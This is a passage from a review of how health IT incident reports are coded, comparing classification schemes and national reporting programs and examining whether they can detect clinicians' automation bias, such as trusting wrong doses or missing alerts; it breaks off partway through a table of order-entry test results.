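Coders classify errors better when they can look beyond the incident report. *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) classified the mechanisms behind prescribing errors at a children's hospital in Sydney. Two pharmacists, who could open the original orders and re-create the errors in a test copy of the software, reached a kappa of 0.80 on 63 errors. In one case, a reviewer thought that a prescriber had entered a child's weight incorrectly, but a closer look at the record showed that the prescriber had accurately copied an out-of-date weight from the emergency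 department's notes. Someone with only an incident report probably could not have discovered this.

More detailed records do not resolve every disagreement between reviewers. Wyatt's reviewers had a kappa of only 0.56 on the help desk tickets, although the tickets were more detailed than the incident reports. They kept disagreeing about whether staff had set up the software incorrectly or had correctly set up a poor design. To decide, they needed to know what the designers had intended, which was often missing from the tickets.

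### One report under three schemes

Suppose that a hospital receives this invented report:

> The patient was given 50 mg of morphine by mouth instead of 5 mg. The screen showed 50 mg and no warning came up. The patient was very drowsy but recovered after treatment.

An inquiry finds that the prescriber had correctly entered 5 milligrams, but a software fault changed the figure on the nurse's screen. It also finds that the hospital had never set an upper dose limit for morphine. Without these findings, the coder could not have ruled out that the prescriber had mistakenly typed 50 and the screen had displayed it correctly.

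| Part of the event | Magrabi and colleagues | Sittig and Singh | Palojoki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed 50 mg | 3.1 Wrong output | Hardware and software | Medication section |
| No warning appeared | 3.4 Local configuration | Clinical content | Usability, under missing alarms |
| The nurse relied on the displayed dose | No code | People | No class |
| The nurse took the lack of a warning as reassurance | No code | People | No class |

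Magrabi's classification describes the software's part in the event well, because the coder can assign both 3.1 and 3.4, and each identifies a fixable problem. Under the Finnish scheme, the coder would have to choose one main class, and the other problem would be missing, at least from the statistics. The sociotechnical model can classify the nurse's part under "people", but that category would apply equally to a nurse who was new to the ward or to a technician who forgot to set the dose limit.

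Use error, category 2.3, requires wrong entry or wrong retrieval of information, so it does not strictly fit the nurse's part. The nurse entered nothing and retrieved exactly what the screen displayed. However, one of the Commission's examples of a use error is simply that a doctor prescribed the wrong medication, so some coders may apply the category to any mistake made with a computer. The total for 2.3 would then combine typing slips with misplaced trust, and nobody could separate them without rereading the reports.

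Suppose the nurse had added one more sentence to the report: "I thought 50 looked high but assumed the system would have flagged it." This would greatly strengthen the evidence for automation bias. The original version does not show whether the nurse had any doubts or other information about the dose. The longer version is close to a textbook omission error, since the nurse noticed a sign of trouble and dismissed it because the software gave no warning. Yet the codes for the software's faults would still be 3.1 and 3.4. A coder might add 2.2, which covers unfamiliarity and gaps in training, if nobody had told the nurse that the system did not check morphine doses. That code would record what the nurse did not know about the software, but not that the nurse had relied on it.

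### The search for a reliance code

The extended version of Magrabi's classification that Wyatt and colleagues used has two codes that come close to fitting the morphine case. "Failure of computer to alert" describes the missing warning more directly than 3.4, but it too describes only the software. "Misreading or misinterpreting displayed information" describes the user and was the most common code among the reports that the reviewer could classify, but it does not fit because the nurse read the screen correctly.

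Palojoki and colleagues began with a Finnish tool that had a category for failing to heed a computer-generated alert. The finished scheme has a usability subclass for problems with alarms. *Preliminary Exploration of Main Elements for Systematic Classification Development* (Vuokko, Vakkuri and Palojoki, 2022) explains that this subclass covers alarm fatigue and alarms that are missing, incorrect or hard to interpret. A coder can therefore record that a clinician relied too little on the software, but not that a clinician relied on it too much. One possible reason is that a dismissed alert may leave a trace in the software's records, while a clinician who trusts a wrong dose does nothing unusual.

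Raban and colleagues' scheme has the closest match for a commission error. Its "editing errors" include failing to change a prefilled order that needed it, and one subcategory covers default times and dates that the prescriber left unchanged. These codes identify cases in which someone accepted what the software offered, but not whether the prescriber trusted the default or never noticed it. The scheme is also of little use for omission errors, because it does not count an error as technology-related if the system failed to prevent it for lack of decision support.

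In Jabin's intensive care case, the central monitoring system lost contact with its server at about 11 a.m. and again at about 1 p.m. without alerting the staff. They discovered the loss at 4 p.m., when they tried to look at the recordings. Jabin classified this silent failure under five schemes: the WHO classification, a version of Magrabi's, the sociotechnical model, and two from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment and organizations.

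One of the schemes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, produced the entry "reduced situational awareness", meaning that the staff did not know the system had failed. It also produced "reliance on manual detection", which refers to the organization's reliance on staff to notice faults, not the staff's reliance on the software. The incident report does not describe what the staff believed during those hours, so Jabin would have had little basis for coding their reliance on the software even if one of the schemes had included a code for it.

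The WHO classification has a wider range of contributing factors than Magrabi's, and a coder might use one of them to record a lapse in the nurse's judgment. But these factors apply to all of medicine, so a count of them would not distinguish trust in software from, say, trust in a colleague's diagnosis. None of these general schemes has a code for relying on wrong output or on the absence of an alert, although researchers have since written schemes for machine learning and generative AI.

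Analysts can add a code for automation bias, as the Dutch researchers did with other terms. The code would best go in its own field, separate from the codes for software faults, so that a coder who suspects automation bias can still record the display error that came first. The new field would also need a "not stated" option, which is the correct answer for the original morphine report. Only the longer version, with the nurse's extra sentence, would justify a "yes".

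## Reports from Australia, England and other national systems

Researchers in several countries have applied Magrabi's classification, or a similar one, to national and regional collections of reports. Most of them distinguish technical problems, which the coder attributes mainly to the software, hardware or data, from use problems, attributed mainly to how people used the system. If a coder recorded automation bias at all, it would probably be among the use problems. The share of use problems ranges from 8% to 64%, and much of the variation seems to come from who collected the reports and how the researchers coded them.

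### Who collected the reports

The first version of the classification was based on 99 Australian incidents from a voluntary database covering one state. Magrabi and colleagues retrieved 123 of its 42,616 reports from 2003 to 2005, then removed duplicates and unrelated reports. The remaining 99, about 0.2% of the total, described 117 problems, of which 55% were technical and 45% were use problems.

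Technical problems mostly delayed clinical tasks, while use problems mostly made staff redo work. Rework implies that someone caught the mistake, so these reports contain little information about wrong output that people kept believing. The researchers examined the consequences of about 68 incidents, judging by the percentages. Of these, 38% had a noticeable consequence but no harm, and 34% had no noticeable consequence.

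England's figures look very different. The National Programme for IT, a government effort to bring electronic systems into the National Health Service (NHS), had its own IT safety team. *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT* (Magrabi, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analyzed all 850 events that this team managed between September 2005 and November 2011. It identified 1,606 problems, of which 92% were technical. Most of the events (68%) were hazards. Another 24% had an observable effect on care, 4% were near misses and 3% (22 events) harmed patients, including three deaths. An IT safety team is an obvious place to report a faulty interface, but few people would think to tell it that a colleague had wrongly trusted what the screen showed.

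The Welsh results have a similar slant. *Classifying Health Information Technology patient safety related incidents* (Warm and Edwards, 2012) examined 149 incidents from January 2009 to May 2011 that staff had filed in the national system as IT or telecommunications "failure/overload". It classified 77% as technical and 10% as use problems, but could not classify the other 13%, mainly telephone incidents. A clinician who followed a plausible but wrong dose would have had little reason to file the incident under "failure/overload".

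*The effects and preventability of 2627 patient safety incidents* (2019) searched the free text of ten years of reports from England and Wales for "computer", "system", "workstation" and "network". Of the 2,557 incidents that the researchers could assess for harm, 82% caused none, 13% caused low harm and 4% caused moderate harm. Fourteen caused severe harm and four contributed to a death. About 18% involved some harm, against 3% of the IT safety team's events. The gap is partly due to the safety team's records of hazards that had not yet affected anyone, which made up two thirds of its total. Without them, the team's figure would be 8%, so the comparison doesn't show that health IT had become more dangerous.

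### Use problems and harm in England

Only 22 of the safety team's events harmed a patient. Use problems made up 25% of the problems in those events and 8% of those in the other events, an odds ratio of 3.98 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34). Magrabi and colleagues summarize this by saying that human factors problems were four times as likely as technical ones to result in harm.

About a quarter of the problems in harmful events were use problems, which does not mean that a quarter of all use problems harmed someone. That reading would put about 150 problems in 22 events, when the average event had fewer than two. Based on the confidence interval, the harmful events probably contained about 40 problems, about ten of them use problems. On those figures, roughly 8% of all use problems occurred in harmful events, compared with 2% of technical problems.

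A difference based on about ten problems could also be largely due to how incidents are reported. Staff report a frozen screen whether or not anyone gets hurt, but a mistyped dose that a colleague corrects may never reach an IT safety team. If people report use problems mainly when a patient comes to harm, those problems will look more dangerous than technical ones even if they are not. Harm also tends to require a human action, since a wrong dose on a screen injures nobody until someone gives it. A coder who knows that a patient was injured may then look harder for what the staff member did wrong. The odds ratio is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous use problems are, and weaker still about automation bias, since use problems also include ordinary slips.

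### Two different results from the same Swedish reports

Jabin, Pan and Nilsson (2024), in *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports*, appear to contradict the English study. They found 120 problems in 90 Swedish incidents and attributed 77 of them (64%) to human factors. Eleven of the incidents (12%) harmed patients. In one of these the patient died, though the report did not attribute the death directly to the incident.

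However, Jabin and Hammar (2022), in *Issues with the Swedish e-prescribing system*, had already used the same 95 reports, from January 2016 to May 2021. They identified 24 incidents involving electronic prescribing and counted 47 problems, of which only five (11%) were use problems. The focus on prescribing explains little of the difference between the studies, because 15 of the 24 prescribing problems in the later study were human, by its itemized counts.

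| Collection | Reports analyzed | Technical problems | Use problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state database, 2003–2005 | 99 | 55% | 45% |
| England's IT safety team, 2005–2011 | 850 | 92% | 8% |
| Wales, 2009–2011 | 149 | 77% | 10% |
| Swedish regions, patient details, 2016–2021 | 90 | 36% | 64% |
| Swedish regions, electronic prescribing, 2016–2021 | 24 | 89% | 11% |

Double counting explains part of the difference. Jabin and Hammar often gave one fault two technical codes, one for the wrong or missing output and one for the software behind it. Counted by incident, use problems appear in at most five of 24 (21%), still far below 64%. The rest of the difference probably depends on how coders treat a wrong entry in a badly designed system. Jabin and colleagues attributed all 18 cases of incorrect information in medical records to human factors, although they warn against blaming users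 without extensive evidence.

Neither result is a good estimate for Sweden as a whole. The researchers contacted 74 people and 15 responded, and two of those 15 supplied about two thirds of the reports.

### Cases in which people relied on the software

Few of the published narratives contain enough detail to identify automation bias. The closest Australian example comes from general practice, where researchers asked 87 general practitioners (GPs) to report IT incidents over 19 months in 2012 and 2013. They received 90 reports, about one per GP. A whole state's database contained only 99, which suggests that asking people directly brings in reports they would not otherwise make.

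Macquarie University's *IT problems in general practice could be putting patient safety at risk* describes technical and use problems in these reports. Some use problems were slips, such as picking the wrong drug from a drop-down menu. In others, GPs used structured notes that were easy to reach on the electronic system and did not check records that were harder to reach. This could be automation bias if the GPs assumed the notes were complete, but busy GPs may also have taken the quicker route without particularly trusting the software.

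Practices also lost data when they moved old records into new software, according to Pulse+IT's *File transfers and software updates causing new hazards for GPs*. This can lead to omission errors, because a blank left by a failed transfer can look exactly like a blank in the record of a patient with no relevant history.

Several Swedish incidents involved information that the software left out or failed to update. In one, the system did not cancel old prescriptions, and patients inadvertently kept taking the drugs. This can hardly be called automation bias on the prescriber's part, because until May 2021 Swedish law did not allow prescribers to see the prescriptions stored in the national repository, so they could not have checked their own list against it.

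In another incident, 30 prescriptions failed to pass from one system to another and a warning appeared. Users noticed the warning and rejected the prescription in 13 cases but misinterpreted the message in the other 17. The misinterpretations were not omission errors, since the software signalled the problem. Perhaps these users expected the prescriptions to go through and read the message accordingly, but an unclear message would have had the same effect.

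Jabin and Pan (2023), in *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, used a separate national repository. Of 46 reports from June 2019 to December 2021, they analyzed only the 31 that involved software faults, so their sample cannot show how common use problems were. They coded three of the 31 as harm or an adverse event. In one, the system did not show medicines whose prescriptions had expired. In another, the system gave no warning when the number of beds exceeded what a regional server could handle, and an alarm did not reach staff. Both faults could lead to omission errors, but the published accounts include no other signs that staff might have noticed.

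In four of the 31 reports, users trusted the software too little. They thought it had lost information that it had correctly withheld under data protection law. Six other reports described two patients' records being active at the same time, and the researchers coded all six as near misses.

Jabin and colleagues mention automation bias as a general tendency to accept information once it is in a system, but they do not identify it in any particular case. The incident reports they studied would rarely have supported such a finding. Of the 17 contributing factors they attributed to staff, ten were unknown or unclear, often because a report recorded that someone had entered wrong information but not why.

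Interviews produced a fuller account of one fault in UK general practice. Appleton, Sadek and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians were oblivious to incorrect logging of test dates*, studied order entry software that logged blood tests under the date the GP requested them instead of the date the patient gave the sample. If a GP raised a patient's dose of a cholesterol drug and ordered a test for the following month, the result would appear in the record as though it came from before the change, and the GP might conclude that nobody had yet tested the new dose.

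The software went live in October 2010, and two practices independently noticed the problem only in January 2011. Practice managers at first retrained the doctors. Appleton and colleagues conclude that users took the software on trust, which is plausible, since GPs knew that they often ordered tests in advance. However, the researchers interviewed the practice staff who had found the error, not those who had missed it. They also acknowledge that other practices may have used the system differently.

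### The cardiovascular risk calculator

Almost a quarter of the English safety team's events (191 of 850) affected at least ten people or several IT systems. A single error can spread far before anyone reports it, as happened with a fault that came to light in 2016. The fault involved QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practice.

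The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), attributes the fault to errors in code mapping, which made some scores too high and others too low. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) explains that QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of clinical codes. TPP said that the tool lacked some codes and that the translation between the two sets contained mistakes. A recorded diagnosis could therefore fail to count properly toward the patient's score.

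*In full*, Geddes's 2016 letter from NHS England to the affected practices, adds that the errors occurred when the calculator took its data automatically from the record. Scores were unaffected when GPs cleared the form and typed in the details themselves. Scores since 2009 may have been wrong, but TPP did not identify the errors until April 2016.

Suppose a patient's true risk was 12% but the calculator showed 8%. From 2014, English guidance recommended offering statins above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough, so the GP would have had no reason to offer one. If the patient had a heart attack five years later, neither the GP nor the patient would have suspected the software or seen an incident to report, because people with a risk of 8% sometimes have heart attacks too.

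TPP estimated that the fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. That is about 100 times the number of incidents that researchers found in ten years of reports from England and Wales. The harm was probably much smaller than this suggests, since the MHRA considered the overall risk low and TPP said that most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment. But a database that counts reports could record the whole episode as one event, or miss it.

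Most of the GPs who accepted these scores were probably reasonable to rely on the software. Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) reports that TPP called the calculator "an advisory tool", and Geddes reminds practices to interpret scores with clinical judgment. But judgment alone is unlikely to distinguish a risk of 8% from one of 12%. GPs could have checked a score by re-entering all the data, but doing this for every patient would have defeated the purpose of a calculator that filled in the data automatically.

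Automation bias is more likely in one group listed in the letter for practices to review first. It included patients who had scored below 20% and were not taking statins, despite having a condition for which doctors recommend statins whatever the score. A GP who knew about the condition but withheld statins because of the low score would have made a commission error. But some of these patients may have refused statins, or developed the condition after the score was calculated.

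The review could not settle such questions. It used each patient's current data, so a higher score might reflect either the original error or the patient's age. For patients already taking statins, the correct untreated score was unknown. Grant Ingrams, a GP on a professional IT committee, pointed out that doctors would also have to work out whether they would have decided differently at the time.

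There have been other cases like the calculator. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* mentions several incidents with algorithms that could have affected the care of thousands of patients. In Ireland, HSE's *NIMIS less than symbol incident* describes a fault in how the national imaging system handled the "<" sign. The fault affected 24,275 examination reports at 33 sites, and in 273 of them it removed the rest of the sentence. A physician reading one of those 273 might not have been able to tell that anything was missing.

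### What England's reporting service asks now

England has since replaced its national incident database. According to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report*, the new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, began in July 2021, and the old database closed on 30 June 2024.

In NHS England's *LFPSE event question flow v12.4* (2026), a person reporting an incident describes what happened, gives the number of patients and chooses which things were involved. Choosing "IT systems or software" leads to questions about how the system was involved in what went wrong, what kind of system it was, who made it and its version. Further questions cover the reference number of any report already made to the supplier and an email address that NHS England's digital team can use to follow up.

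The maker and version number could help analysts recognize that reports from many practices describe the same fault. The form also has a separate route for risks, which would suit an error like the one in QRISK2 better than an incident report. It asks which groups of patients are at risk and lets the reporter answer that the risk is widespread.

Like MAUDE's coded fields, the IT questions leave out the user's reasoning. The form has questions about how people's actions differed from what they intended, but it seems to show them only when the reporter selects none of the listed things. A nurse who gave the wrong dose because the screen showed it, and who selected "IT systems or software", would have to explain this in the free-text description.

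## Electronic health record events in US reporting programs

In a Pennsylvania study of electronic health records, about three quarters of the problems involved how people used the system, compared with 8% of the problems that England's IT safety team recorded over many of the same years. Much of the difference probably comes from who describes the event. Pennsylvania's reports come mainly from hospital risk managers, who collect accounts from clinical staff. A nurse, for example, knows when she has typed the wrong dose but can seldom tell when a faulty interface has changed a correct one.

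### Pennsylvania's short reports

In 2012, Sparnon and Marella of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analyzed 3,099 reports of events involving electronic records. They searched the state's database for the names of record systems and for words such as "EHR", "dropdown", "default" and "mouse". The search returned 8,003 reports from June 2004 to May 2012.

An analyst read 1,567 of these, a random fifth, and judged 933 (about 60%) relevant. The rest included reports that mentioned the record only in passing, such as one noting that staff had documented a fall in it, and reports that did not specify whether the chart was electronic. The analyst also excluded manual errors outside the record, such as taking the wrong drug from a cabinet. That rule could exclude a case like the Dilantin one, in which a nurse followed a dispensing cabinet's display, if the report did not mention the display.

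A text classifier trained on the analyst's decisions then selected 2,500 of the other 6,436 reports, and analysts confirmed that 2,166 of these were relevant. Nobody read the 3,936 reports it rejected. If the 6,436 reports resembled the random sample, about 3,830 of them were relevant, and the classifier missed more than 40% of those.

The classifier also seems to have favored medication errors, which made up 91% of the relevant reports it found but 59% of those in the random sample. Errors in procedures, treatments and tests made up 6% and 31%, respectively. The published figure of 81% for medication errors combines the two groups, so the random sample is the better guide to what the search returned.

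Reporters rated 89% of the events as errors that did no harm and 10% as unsafe conditions. Fifteen events caused temporary harm. In the only case of significant harm, staff gave ampicillin to a patient with a documented penicillin allergy, and the patient went into shock. The allergy was in the electronic record but was not linked to the pharmacy's drug dictionary, which probably prevented a warning. Someone may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, but the published account does not describe what the staff saw or checked.

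Sparnon and Marella coded the reports with Magrabi's classification, adding four codes. Wrong input made up 47% of the 3,946 problems, compared with 3% in the MAUDE reports that Magrabi and colleagues had analyzed. Software functionality faults made up 1%, compared with 32% in MAUDE. Engineers write many of the MAUDE reports, which partly explains the contrast. In addition, many Pennsylvania hospitals classify computer and network failures as "infrastructure failures", and those reports go to the state health department, where the Authority's analysts cannot see them.

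The analysts suspected that interruptions and multitasking contributed to some of the errors, but they could code these factors only if the report mentioned them. They coded such factors seven times. Reliance on the software would be at least as easy for a reporter to leave out.

### Default values

A default is a dose, time or other value that the software uses unless the user changes it. Accepting a wrong default can be a commission error. Sparnon and Marella found 70 problems in which a user left a default unchanged and 221 in which the system replaced someone's entry with a default.

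After corresponding with Magrabi, they created a code for the second group and moved the first into "failure to update data", which also covers staff forgetting to document a dose or transcribe an order. The 70 problems most likely to include commission errors were therefore counted in a total of 762 and could no longer be identified from the codes.

Among the examples published in the study, one report from the second group comes closest to automation bias. A pharmacist entered the correct start date for Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, but the interface with the nurses' dose-recording system changed the date to the next day. The nurse signed off the order without confirming it, and the patient missed a dose.

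The analysts gave this report four codes, including one for not looking at the complete record. The output was wrong and the nurse had a chance to check it, but the report does not include the nurse's reason for signing.

The Authority later examined 324 reports about defaults. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds EHR Errors Related to Default Values Could Affect Patient Safety* (2013), 3% of them led to unsafe conditions or longer hospital stays. In 128 of the reports, someone had failed to change a default. When the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) announced the results, Sparnon urged hospitals to consider whether users could easily distinguish data entered by a person from data entered by the system. If they can't, a nurse may accept a default because she believes a physician chose it. She then believes she is trusting a colleague, so even an interview might not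 reveal any trust in the software.

In 2015, according to HealthLeaders, Pennsylvania added a question about the role of health IT in the event to its form, and the Authority has since studied medication errors in more detail. Reports about electronic records had already been increasing up to 2012, as Sparnon and Marella expected while more hospitals adopted these records. Across the whole database, Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 3.6% more reports than in 2024, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days.

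### ECRI's nine-week collection

ECRI, a nonprofit research organization, runs one of the large patient safety organizations. In April 2012 it asked members and partner organizations to submit at least ten health IT events each. Its *Deep Dive* report, published that December, covers 171 events from 36 facilities over nine weeks, an average of fewer than five per facility. Some of the events had arrived as routine reports. Karen Zimmer, ECRI's medical director, told HealthLeaders that the events were "just the tip of the iceberg".

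Like reports to ECRI, Pennsylvania's reports are confidential and cannot be obtained for lawsuits, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* for 2014. An important difference may be that many of ECRI's reporters knew they were contributing to a study of health IT, so they had a reason to describe the software's part in the event.

One person classified all 171 events with Magrabi's scheme and found 211 problems, of which 56% were technical and 44% were use problems. The five most common types made up 64% of the total:

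| Problem | Share of 211 problems |
|---|---|
| Data failed to pass properly between systems | 16% |
| Wrong input | 14% |
| Software configuration | 13% |
| Wrong record retrieved | 11% |
| Software functionality | 9% |

Facilities gave harm scores to 124 of the events. ECRI Institute counted eight of these as harmful, including three that may have caused or contributed to a death. The scores are not entirely reliable, since it found that they did not always match the reporters' classification of events as incidents, near misses or unsafe conditions.

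In one report, a nurse described opening a patient's medication screen and seeing two drugs, "so I scanned the medication labels and gave the medications at 17:00". The nurse later realized that the medication administration sheet listed both drugs for bedtime. ECRI linked the event to the hospital's mix of paper and electronic records, and suggested that staff lacked training in using them together.

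This report is better evidence of reliance than the Lovenox report, because the nurse gave the screen as the reason for acting and a second source contradicted it. However, the nurse may not have known that the sheet needed checking, or may have misunderstood what the screen was for. If the hospital had taught staff to work from the screen, following it was reasonable.

ECRI also interviewed some of the organizations that had reported harm. One hospital's electronic medication record cut off part of the text of its morphine orders. A cancer patient had one order for an extended-release form every 12 hours and another for a smaller, immediate-release dose when needed, but both appeared only as "morphine". When the patient complained of pain, staff gave both at once. The patient stopped breathing and needed resuscitation.

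According to the interview, the hospital's old paper records had clearly shown which form of the drug to give. Staff who were used to those records might have assumed that the new display was just as complete. If so, this would be an omission error, provided other information was at hand. ECRI's account does not include what the staff thought or whether they compared the packages.

The collection also includes a case in which a physician ordered several pain drugs for the same purpose and the software gave no alert. A nurse did not treat the lack of an alert as approval and asked the pharmacist to review the order, and the patient did not receive all of the drugs. Such near misses can help analysts identify missing alerts before another clinician relies on the software to give a warning.

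### When reporters leave the health IT question blank

A patient safety organization's routine data are much less focused. Mardon and colleagues used the databases of ECRI and UHC, an alliance of academic medical centers, for their 2014 federal analysis. Only 13,640 of the 312,881 reports in ECRI's database had an answer to the health IT question. Of these answers, 75% were "no", 19% were "unknown" and 5.5% (755) were "yes".

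In UHC's data, which were more complete, 4.2% of the answers were "yes". About 20 organizations using UHC's system had not turned the question on, so a blank does not necessarily mean that the reporter overlooked the software.

UHC's analysts then compared the answers with the narratives. They read 2,260 reports marked "yes" and confirmed that 1,559 (69%) involved health IT. In a random sample of 500 marked "no", they found six (1.2%) that involved health IT. Reports marked "no" far outnumbered those marked "yes", so Mardon and colleagues estimated that reporters had wrongly marked "no" for about a quarter of the true health IT events.

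That estimate is weak because it rests on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval around 1.2% runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which would put the missed share between roughly 11% and 42%. The analysts also read only the 15 narratives that contained words such as "computer" or "software", so they would have missed any event the reporter described in other words.

Search terms also affected the results from ECRI's database. Its analysts narrowed 10,717 possible health IT reports to 1,202 by requiring the word "order" together with "record" or "document", which would favor reports about order entry. They confirmed 671 as health IT events, and computerized order entry was involved in 53% of them, compared with about 30% of UHC's confirmed events. Mardon and colleagues warn against using the ECRI sample to infer patterns of events.

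In UHC's sample, 53% of events included an error in entering or retrieving data. Staff had overlooked information in 13% and had not looked for it in 9%. Forty-five events involved missing alerts or inadequate decision support, and users ignored or overrode an alert in 12. The 45 reports describe what the software lacked but not whether anyone had relied on it, so these figures do not show that omission errors were more common than alert fatigue.

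The analysis identifies one kind of reliance. Communication between colleagues or departments sometimes failed because staff relied entirely on electronic transmission. A physician who assumes that a sent order has arrived may be making an omission error if there are signs that nobody is acting on it. Mardon and colleagues describe the pattern without individual cases, so readers cannot tell whether such signs existed.

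### What investigators found at the Veterans Health Administration

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the largest integrated health care system in the United States, created an office in 2005 to investigate safety concerns about health IT. Reporting is voluntary. Clinicians usually start by telling their local IT staff, who look into the problem and pass it on if they need national support.

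*An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns* (Meeks, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes how investigators then obtain an account from the person who noticed the problem, examine the software's logs and talk to technical specialists. They also try to reproduce the event with test patients in the live system. An investigation takes about 30 days on average, and the case descriptions in the study were two to four single-spaced pages long.

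Meeks and colleagues selected 100 consecutive, closed and sufficiently detailed investigations from 344 staff-reported concerns. The investigations dated from August 2009 to May 2013. They attributed 74 of the 100 concerns to unsafe technology, 25 to unsafe use and one to a failure to monitor safety. Seventy involved at least two dimensions of Sittig and Singh's sociotechnical model, such as a software fault combined with a gap in communication.

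In one case, a pharmacist approving an order for a diuretic accidentally entered too large a dose. The software correctly warned about it, but this warning was known for false alarms, and the pharmacist overrode it. A nurse then gave the patient the approved dose, not knowing that it differed from the prescribed one.

An ordinary report might have recorded only that the patient received too much of the drug. Investigators found that a warning had appeared and learned why the pharmacist dismissed it. These findings point to alert fatigue rather than an omission error. The nurse relied on a wrong dose in the system but, on the published account, had little reason to doubt it because a pharmacist had approved it.

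Another case may be an omission error. A patient with an allergy to ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, came to an emergency department with high blood pressure. The allergy was on a list at another VA facility, but a network problem stopped the software from checking it. The patient received an ACE inhibitor and needed treatment for an allergic reaction. The prescriber may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the drug was safe. A reviewer can't establish this from the published summary, because it leaves out whether the prescriber had asked about allergies or could see that the remote check had failed.

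Other concerns involved software that could show one patient's images next to another patient's record. Meeks and colleagues point out that a user may wrongly assume both belong to the same person. If the image carried the other patient's name, acting on it could be a commission error.

### The same event in each program

If the diuretic overdose had happened in a Pennsylvania hospital before 2012, the report might have read "pharmacist entered wrong dose in EHR; patient monitored, no harm". An analyst would have coded it as wrong input. Someone reporting to ECRI might have added that the software produced too many false alarms, especially if the hospital already wanted the supplier to fix them. Only the VA's procedure required someone to look for the warning in the logs or try to reproduce it.

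| Source | Events analyzed | Use problems | Closest example of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 3,099 | About 75% of problems | A nurse signed off a wrong start date |
| ECRI's nine-week collection | 171 | 44% of problems | A nurse gave drugs early because they were on the screen |
| UHC's confirmed events | 1,559 | Data entry or retrieval errors in 53% of events | Staff relied on electronic messages alone |
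| VA | 100 | 25% of concerns | A patient received a drug after an allergy check failed |

These figures cannot establish that people blame the user less when they investigate an event more closely, though that may be true. Pennsylvania's search words included "selection" and "mouse", which are more likely to find mistakes by users, while the VA's reports usually passed through IT staff first. A fair test would have coders classify the same events twice, once from the original report and once from the completed investigation.

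The VA's files are the most promising of these sources for finding automation bias because they can combine a witness's account with evidence of what the software did. ECRI's narratives can show reliance on the software when a reporter explains an action, and its interviews can add to them. Pennsylvania's reports are better for finding possible cases, which a hospital could then follow up by talking to the clinician.

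Even a full investigation may not include the clinician's reasoning. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a later VA study, used root cause analyses, in which a local team investigates why an event happened. The team may not include an IT professional, and the VA trains the managers who assemble these teams to focus on systems rather than individual errors. This focus is sensible for preventing future events, but a team could find and repair a broken allergy check without asking what the prescriber took the absence of an alert to mean.

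## Order entry errors in medication error reporting programs

The VA's investigators could reproduce an event because they had access to the software in which it happened. Medication error reporting programs usually receive only a form about each error, but they receive enough forms for researchers to identify recurring errors and test whether software stops them. Schiff, Amato and colleagues (2015) did this in *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors*, using reports to MEDMARX, a voluntary US program, and found that most of the wrong orders went through.

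### What a medication error report records

*A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting* gives the standard US definition of a medication error: a preventable event that may lead to patient harm or to inappropriate use of a drug. This includes an incorrect order that a pharmacist corrects before anyone gives the drug. The reporter usually records the stage of the error (such as prescribing or administering), its type (such as a wrong dose), its severity, and one or more causes from a list. MEDMARX and Pennsylvania's state system both grade severity with letters. In Pennsylvania, an error graded C or above reached the patient, and one graded E or above caused harm.

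Suppose a physician typed 2,000 milligrams for a child who needed 200, using a program with no upper limit for the drug, and someone reported the error. The coded fields might read "prescribing", "wrong dose" and "computer entry". These are accurate but describe only the typing slip. An analyst could not tell from them that the program had failed to warn the physician, let alone whether the physician was counting on a warning.

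The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, launched the medication error reporting program MEDMARX in 1999. In 2003, as more reports suggested that order entry software contributed to errors, it added computerized order entry to the program's list of causes. Computer entry and order entry errors soon became the third most common contributing cause.

### The software's role in the MEDMARX reports

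From January 2003 to April 2010, MEDMARX received 1.04 million reports. Reporters marked order entry as a contributing cause in 63,040 of them (6.1%), and only 191 of those described harm. At most institutions, central quality staff collected accounts from the wards and entered them, so the person who filled in the form had often not seen the order entry screen.

Three clinical pharmacists read those 191 and a random sample of the rest, 10,060 reports in all. They coded what happened and why using only the information in each report, and chose "unknown" if that information was not enough. When coding how the error might have been prevented, they could also draw on their own knowledge.

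The most common errors were missing or incorrect directions for taking the drug (2,088 reports), followed by wrong doses and wrong or missing quantities (877 each). The reason was "unknown" in 5,326 reports. Although every reporter had marked order entry as a cause, the pharmacists could determine its role in only 49.8% of the reports. When two pharmacists coded the same reports, they agreed on the reason 64% of the time (kappa 0.58).

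The 25 most common reasons include an alert that someone ignored or overrode (153 reports), but not an alert that failed to appear. Missing alerts show up only indirectly, in the pharmacists' suggestions for prevention, which included checks for duplicate orders in 403 reports and dose range checks in 212. These suggestions are expert opinions that a check would have helped, not evidence that the software lacked one or that the prescriber expected one.

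### Entering the errors again

Schiff and colleagues then turned the most frequent, serious and testable errors into 18 scenarios, including overdoses, wrong units and drugs the patient was allergic to. They tested these at 16 sites, which used 13 different order entry systems. At each site, one or two people, mostly physicians, with at least a year's experience of the system entered the orders for test patients. These users knew the orders were wrong, but the researchers asked them to proceed as they normally would, including any usual workarounds for getting an order through.

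They attempted 375 wrong orders, of which 18 proved untestable. The results for the other 357 were:

| Result | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once, with no warning | 100 | 28.0% |
| Accepted after a minor workaround, with no warning | 101 | 28.3% |
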